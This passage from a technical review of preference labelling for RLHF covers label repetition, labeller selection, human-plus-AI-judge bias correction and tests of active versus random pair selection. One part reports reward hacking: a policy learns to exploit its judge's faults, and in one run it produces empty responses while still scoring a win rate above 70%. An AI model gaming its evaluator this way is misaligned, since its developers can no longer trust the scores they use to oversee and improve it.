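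Repeated labels also let developers estimate how often people disagree, which with single labels requires a model that links different pairs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, restoring the pairs with widely scattered labels lowered the RewardBench score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using all the labels on each pair instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3. These results support filtering labels that developers have already bought, but they do not show that buying three to five labels per pair was better than buying single labels on three to five times as many pairs.

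Reducing repeated labels to a majority vote can exaggerate the gap in reward between two responses. With a true gap of 1, a single label favours the better response 73% of the time, while a majority of three favours it 82% of the time. A reward model trained on the majority's choice would learn a gap of 1.5. Training on the three separate labels avoids this exaggeration.

### Choosing the labeller

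*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* selects the labeller along with the pair. Its model gives each person a reliability a for each subject, so someone may be careful about law and careless about music. Like attention in Xing's model, this reliability multiplies the reward gap, so the information in a label becomes

a² · σ′(a·Δ) · zzᵀ.

The algorithm then applies the D-optimal rule to every combination of pair and labeller.

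The paper proves that the most reliable labeller is not always the most informative. When two options differ in reward by 1, a label from someone with a reliability of 1 carries 3.3 times as much information as a label from someone with a reliability of 0.5. When the options differ by 6, the less reliable person's label carries 4.6 times as much, because the more reliable person nearly always picks the higher-reward option, while the other's occasional mistakes reveal how large the difference is.

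This advantage depends on the mistakes following the sigmoid. A careless click unrelated to the responses gives no information about the gap between them. The advantage also applies only to estimating the size of the gap, since the more reliable person is always better for finding the order. The paper uses the theorem to justify including people from other fields when comparing answers to legal questions. But the theorem is about differences in noise, so it gives no reason to expect useful new perspectives from them.

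In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), an algorithm that chose whom to ask earned more reward on a simulated conference-recommendation task than one that asked people at random. The algorithm that asked at random tried all the options about equally often and typically failed to find the best one.

Selecting labellers by reliability can also change whose preferences the reward model learns. A person whose tastes are opposed to the majority's will contradict its choices. A model that does not allow negative reliability will treat this real disagreement as noise and estimate their reliability as near zero. The information formula then gives their labels almost no value, so the algorithm stops requesting them.

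Relying on a few favoured people also tends to leave a larger average bias in the labels. If labellers' personal biases in the reward gap have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average bias of ten labellers has a standard deviation of about 0.16, however many labels each one gives. With 100 labellers, it falls to 0.05.

### Dividing pairs between people and AI judges

AI labels are cheap enough for developers to get one for every pair, so they have to decide where to add human labels. Pooling the two kinds of label does not remove the AI judge's bias. If people prefer a certain type of response 73% of the time and the AI judge prefers it 50% of the time, pooling 1,000 human labels with 9,000 AI labels gives a preference rate of 52%.

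Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the human labels to measure the bias and subtract it. Their method has the judge label the human-labelled pairs too, and trains on

loss on AI labels − (loss with AI labels − loss with human labels),

where the bracket covers only the pairs that people labelled. In the example, the judge's rate is 23 points too low on those pairs, so the correction restores 73%.

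The precision of the correction depends on how well the judge predicts individual human labels. If the judge and the human agree 90% of the time, the difference between their labels has a variance of at most 0.10, compared with 0.25 for human labels that favour each side equally often. With plentiful AI labels, 1,000 human labels can then estimate a preference rate as precisely as 2,500 could alone. On a near-tie, two independent labels agree half the time, so the variance of the difference is 0.5 and 1,000 human labels with the correction are only as precise as 500 without it. AI labels therefore reduce the need for human labels least on the pairs that near-tie rules select.

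The human-labelled responses may also come from a different model than the AI-labelled ones. Xia and colleagues correct for this by weighting each human-labelled pair by how many times more likely the model behind the AI-labelled data is to produce both responses. These weights can become extreme for long texts. If that model gives each word 1.05 times the probability that the other model does, a pair of 100-word responses gets a weight of about 17,000. Collecting human and AI labels on responses from the same model avoids the problem.

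For each item, *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) sets the probability of buying each type of label to minimise the variance of the final estimate within an expected budget. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does something similar for comparing language models. Its method can also use the judge's prediction as an input to a fitted model, which should learn to ignore the judge where its predictions are poor.

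If human labels cost the same for every type of pair, a standard result from survey sampling is that the fraction of each type sent to people should be proportional to the standard deviation of the difference between human and AI labels. Suppose the AI judge disagrees with people on 5% of factual pairs and 40% of pairs about humour, and errs equally often in each direction. A humour pair should then be √8, or about 2.8, times as likely as a factual pair to go to a person.

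If a fixed cut-off sends only uncertain pairs to people, they never see the judge's confident mistakes. Developers can instead assign pairs by probability, so that every pair has some chance of a human label. They can then weight each selected pair by the inverse of its chance to get an estimate for the whole pool.

Human labels can also improve the AI judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gave AI judges nearly the same guidelines as the human labellers, along with up to eight labelled examples retrieved for each new pair. A single human label, including a mistaken one, can then influence many AI labels.

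*DIAL* (2026) combines judgments from up to 21 AI judges with a small number of human comparisons. When human comparisons were few, they often gave no finite estimate on their own, while the combined methods still predicted human choices well. Using the human comparisons to revise the judges' consensus helped mainly when AI judgments were scarce. When AI judgments were abundant, revising the consensus added little to a simpler method that used it as a fixed anchor.

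## Tests of active selection against random labelling

An active rule takes extra computation and engineering, so it has to beat random labelling to be worth using. Experiments have given mixed results. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more than tenfold saving in labels and Ji and colleagues about a twofold one, while Gleave and Irving found no gain. Some of this variation comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

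### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test changes only the rule for choosing pairs to label. Active and random selection get the same number of labels, including any that active selection needs for a warm-up or for fitting its uncertainty estimates. They choose from the same pool of prompts and responses, because a gain from a better pool could be mistaken for a gain from the rule. They also train the same kind of model, with the same algorithm, number of updates and amount of tuning. The comparison behind the tenfold figure fails this last condition because it also changed the training method.

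The comparison should also include compute, since active methods often save labels by generating and scoring many more responses. The evaluator should be separate from the labeller, because a policy can learn to exploit a judge's faults, and the same judge will then score the exploitation as improvement.

Comparing a selection rule with a random baseline shows whether the rule helps, but not why. Afrin and Shihab propose a stricter protocol for testing a rule that selects the prompts on which several AI judges disagree most. One control group is a random sample of the same size from the same pool. Others match the selected prompts on response length or initial reward, because judges may disagree more about long answers or hard prompts. If a length-matched control does as well as the rule, the disagreement itself added nothing. Their pilot included only the random control.

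### A negative result in online DPO

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared one active rule with random selection in online DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. The labels came from AI judges of very different quality, ranging from a small reward model based on DeBERTa to three sizes of GPT-5. Each policy trained for 625 steps, with three random seeds per setting.

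The active rule works in two stages.

1. For each prompt, the policy generates several responses, and the rule averages −log π(y|x) over them to estimate the policy's entropy. It keeps the prompts with the highest values.
2. Among the response pairs for those prompts, it selects the ones with the largest implicit reward gap, which is the gap implied by the policy's own probabilities.

This is a version of Muldrew and colleagues' method. It is not a test of near-tie rules, which would prefer the smallest gaps. It is not a test of epistemic rules either, because neither stage measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about people's preferences. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists several alternatives, including BAL-PM, which combines epistemic uncertainty with diversity of prompts. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that testing a single rule is a limitation. The entropy formula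 also sums over every word of a response, so it probably favours prompts that draw long answers.

Oh and colleagues measured win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained policy's response to the starting policy's. Across the 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, the active rule had the higher average win rate in 10 and random selection in 17. They describe the active rule's gains as negligible, but it did clearly worse with GPT-5 judges, losing all six comparisons to random selection by between 3 and 19 percentage points. When the full GPT-5 model labelled responses from Qwen2.5-7B, random selection reached a win rate of 54.7% and the active rule 49.0%, slightly below the 50% expected of an unchanged policy.

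This may be because, under DPO's loss, a label that agrees with a large implicit reward gap barely changes the policy, so the rule tends to use labels on differences the policy has already learned.

The active rule sometimes prevented a loss of general ability. Oh and colleagues measured average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. In the harmlessness tests, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 points with random selection when the safety-focused Beaver-7B supplied the labels, and 12.4 points when DeBERTa did. With the active rule, its accuracy changed by less than half a point in both cases. But on UltraFeedback with labels from a Skywork reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points under either method. Across all the tests, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points six times with random selection and three times with the active rule. One collapsed run out of three can produce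 an average loss this large, so the difference is weak evidence of a stabilising effect.

The judge that labelled the pairs also measured the win rate, which can make the win rate misleading. In a Gemma-2B example with Beaver-7B as the judge, the average response was initially 206 characters long, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The win rate was still above 70%. Win rates from the weaker judges are therefore weak evidence of which policy is better. The GPT-5 comparisons are more trustworthy because benchmark accuracy barely changed in them.

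Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random selection, a ratio of 20.2. The extra time matters a lot when AI labels are nearly free, but much less with human labels. Even at $10 per GPU-hour, the extra 172 seconds would cost less than 50 cents, and a single human label costs a dollar or more.

### ActiveUltraFeedback's nine rules

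Melikidze and colleagues found large gains from active selection with a very different pool. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they generated responses from 30 language models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. An epistemic neural network built on an existing reward model predicted a score and an uncertainty range for each response. A large Qwen model then scored each response in the selected pair from 1 to 5.

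They used each rule's dataset to train a new reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO. Both started from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2 and the policies on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. The labelling judge therefore did not evaluate the results.

The next table shows the nine rules. The score gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. The last two columns give the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

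| Rule | Pair selected | Score gap | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the other three | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after judging every one | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Responses from a 32B and a 0.6B Qwen model | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Widest range of preference probability | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
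| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that could each be the best | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A likely best response and its strongest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | A possible best and a possible worst response | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible reward gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues designed the selection rules DRTS and DeltaUCB to favour pairs with large predicted gaps in score. DRTS (double reverse Thompson sampling) draws a random score for every response from within its uncertainty range and picks the response with the highest score, then draws again and picks the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference between one response's upper limit and the other's lower limit, so it favours both large gaps and high uncertainty.

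For policy training, the four rules with score gaps above 1.6 all gained at least 0.111, and the five with gaps below 1 gained at most 0.046. DeltaQwen did best, although it is not an active rule. It needs no labels because it assumes that the larger model's response is better. However, its dataset produced by far the worst reward model. DeltaUCB's dataset produced the best, but random selection also did fairly well. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality gaps for reward modelling.

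Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, an at least sixfold reduction in labelled pairs. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset collected without active selection.

These gains are less impressive because Melikidze and colleagues tried 12 settings for each active rule and kept the best for each use, while random selection had nothing to tune. When they repeated the procedure with five random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, both lower than in the main results but still more than twice the gain from random selection.

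The average reward model gains in the repeats were 0.277 and 0.282, almost the same as the 0.278 from random selection. The paper does not specify which settings the repeats used, so those settings may not have been the best for reward modelling. On three other sets of prompts, DeltaUCB beat random selection by 0.023 to 0.039 in reward modelling. The evidence therefore suggests a small gain for reward models and a large one for DPO policies.

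The advantage also shrinks with other training algorithms. With IPO, random selection gained 0.123, compared with 0.158 for DRTS and 0.126 for DeltaUCB. With SimPO, which scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference policy, random selection gained 0.166, compared with 0.181 for DRTS and 0.175 for DeltaUCB. Random selection needed a large dataset to get this close, so large-gap rules may still need fewer labels under these algorithms.

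Generating all the responses took an estimated 600 GPU-hours, and the selection loop took 32. Random selection would take only about 40 GPU-hours, because it could pick two of the 30 models before generating anything. At $10 per GPU-hour, the extra compute for active selection would cost about $6,000, compared with at least $60,000 for 60,000 human labels.

### Why large-gap pairs can train a policy well

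A label on a pair with a true reward gap of 4 carries about one-fourteenth as much information about the gap's size as a label on a near-tie. But DPO does not have to measure the gap precisely to improve the policy. When training starts, the policy's implicit gap is zero on every pair, so each label pushes with a force of 0.5 towards the response that the labeller chose. The average push towards the better response is

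σ(Δ*) − 1/2,

where Δ* is the true gap. This is 0.05 for a gap of 0.2 and 0.48 for a gap of 4. On the near-tie, 45 labels in 100 push the wrong way and cancel most of the rest. On the one-sided pair, almost every label pushes the right way.

The policy therefore learns quickly which features separate good responses from bad ones. The judge's scores support this account. Double Thompson sampling selected excellent responses, with average scores of 4.86 for the chosen ones and 4.58 for the rejected ones, but the resulting policy barely improved. DRTS's chosen responses averaged slightly lower, at 4.75, while its rejected ones averaged only 1.97. Melikidze and colleagues based their rules on the delta learning hypothesis (Geng et al., 2025), which holds that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the absolute quality of the responses.

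A pair can be useful for training but not worth labelling. If a reward model can already predict the winner with near certainty, developers can train on the pair without a human label, much as DeltaQwen did. Large-gap pairs also become less useful as the policy improves, because it learns to avoid the bad responses and the gradients shrink.

This also explains why two rules that both favour large gaps gave such different results. Oh and colleagues' rule used the policy's own implicit gap, so it selected pairs that the policy already distinguished. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model, which can produce large gaps that the policy has not yet learned.

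### The 2017 ablation and later tests

Christiano and colleagues made an early comparison of active and random selection in 2017. Their standard method drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. In an ablation, they chose the pairs at random and changed nothing else. They used 700 labels for each simulated robotics task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement led to worse performance than selecting at random. Human error cannot explain this result, because a program supplied the labels and always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

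Collecting labels throughout training had a clearer effect than active selection. When all the labels were collected at the start of training, agents sometimes learned only part of the task. In Pong, for example, an agent could learn to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies.

Later experiments in control tasks also gave mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that selecting by disagreement helped on some simulated robot tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. In *LEMUR* (2026), choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed gave a modest gain over uniform sampling.

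*RENEW* (2026) used preferences to train models that predict how an environment behaves. On two small control problems, uniform sampling did better than selection by disagreement when training lasted about 1,560 steps. *RENEW* suggests that disagreement is a noisy guide to error in these continuous environments, and that targeted selection helps more when training is shorter.

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2017 ablation exactly. The closest test from 2026 is Zhou and Biyik's comparison of active and random selection with five uncertainty estimators on 12 control tasks. Information gain was the only rule that did at least about as well as random selection with all five estimators. Disagreement and entropy each did worse than random selection with at least one. The choice of rule could therefore explain some of the difference between the 2017 and later results.

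*Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* offers another explanation for failures in control tasks. Many rules select old behaviour that the current policy is unlikely to repeat, so the labels provide little information about what the policy does now.

### Results side by side

The gains in this table use different scales, so they are comparable only within a study.

| Study and rule | What is trained | Source of labels | Baseline | Gain |
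|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues: disagreement | Reward model and control policy | Program using true reward | Random pairs | Mixed, negative on some tasks |
| Gleave and Irving: disagreement | Reward model for summaries | People | Random pairs | None |
| Zhou and Biyik: information gain | Reward model for control tasks | Simulated, with some errors | Random pairs | −0.02 to 0.12, depending on the estimator |
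| *LEMUR*: entropy | Control policy | Simulated | Uniform sampling | Modest |
| Ji and colleagues: small predicted gaps, with the model labelling the rest | DPO policy | Existing dataset | All pairs | About half the labels for a similar score |
| Asghari and colleagues: variance of predicted preference | Reward model and policy | Large reward model | Offline training on random pairs | Over tenfold fewer labels, partly from online training |
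| Oh and colleagues: high entropy, then large implicit gap | Online DPO policy | AI judges | Random pairs | Higher win rate in 10 of 27 tests |
| Melikidze and colleagues: InfoMax | DPO policy | AI judge | Random pairs | −0.030 |
| Melikidze and colleagues: DRTS | DPO policy | AI judge | Random pairs | 0.081 |
| Melikidze and colleagues: DeltaUCB | Reward model | AI judge | Random pairs | 0.061, but near zero in repeated runs |

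### Explaining the conflict

The choice of active selection rule matters. Melikidze and colleagues kept the pool, judge and training method the same, and the policy gains from their active rules ranged from 0.016 to 0.127. A negative result for one rule is therefore weak evidence against the others.

The pool of responses probably matters about as much. Thirty models of very different sizes produce many pairs with large differences in quality, while samples from a single policy tend to be similar. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with online DPO, pairing the predicted best and worst of eight responses from the current policy gave almost the same final reward as ordinary sampling, which supports this explanation. Running DRTS on responses from one policy would test it more directly.

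The contribution of uncertainty estimates is less clear. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, changing the estimator while keeping the same rule turned a slight loss into a substantial gain. But MaxMin, which uses no uncertainty estimates, trained policies almost as well as DRTS and DeltaUCB. Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that picks the largest predicted gap alone, so the uncertainty ranges may have added little. Their predictions also came from a reward model already trained on other preference data, which the label savings do not count. Developers in a specialised field may have no such model.

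Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models leave little room for better selection, because a policy's own responses already provide a rich training signal. Their results do not fit this explanation well. In the harmlessness test with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection raised Qwen3-1.7B's win rate to 85%, while the active rule reached only 66%, so the model could have improved much more than it did under the active rule. Melikidze and colleagues also found large gains with a bigger model than any Oh and colleagues used. Selection might still matter less for much larger models, which neither study tested.

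Both of these studies used AI judges, so simulated labels cannot explain why they disagree. Simulated labels do limit how far the positive results apply to people. Gleave and Irving used human labels and found no gain from active selection. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from crowd workers, none of their methods predicted the preferences well, which they attribute to the workers' differing preferences. Large-gap rules should tolerate human error better than near-tie rules, since people rarely misjudge one-sided comparisons, but Melikidze and colleagues did not test theirs with human labellers.
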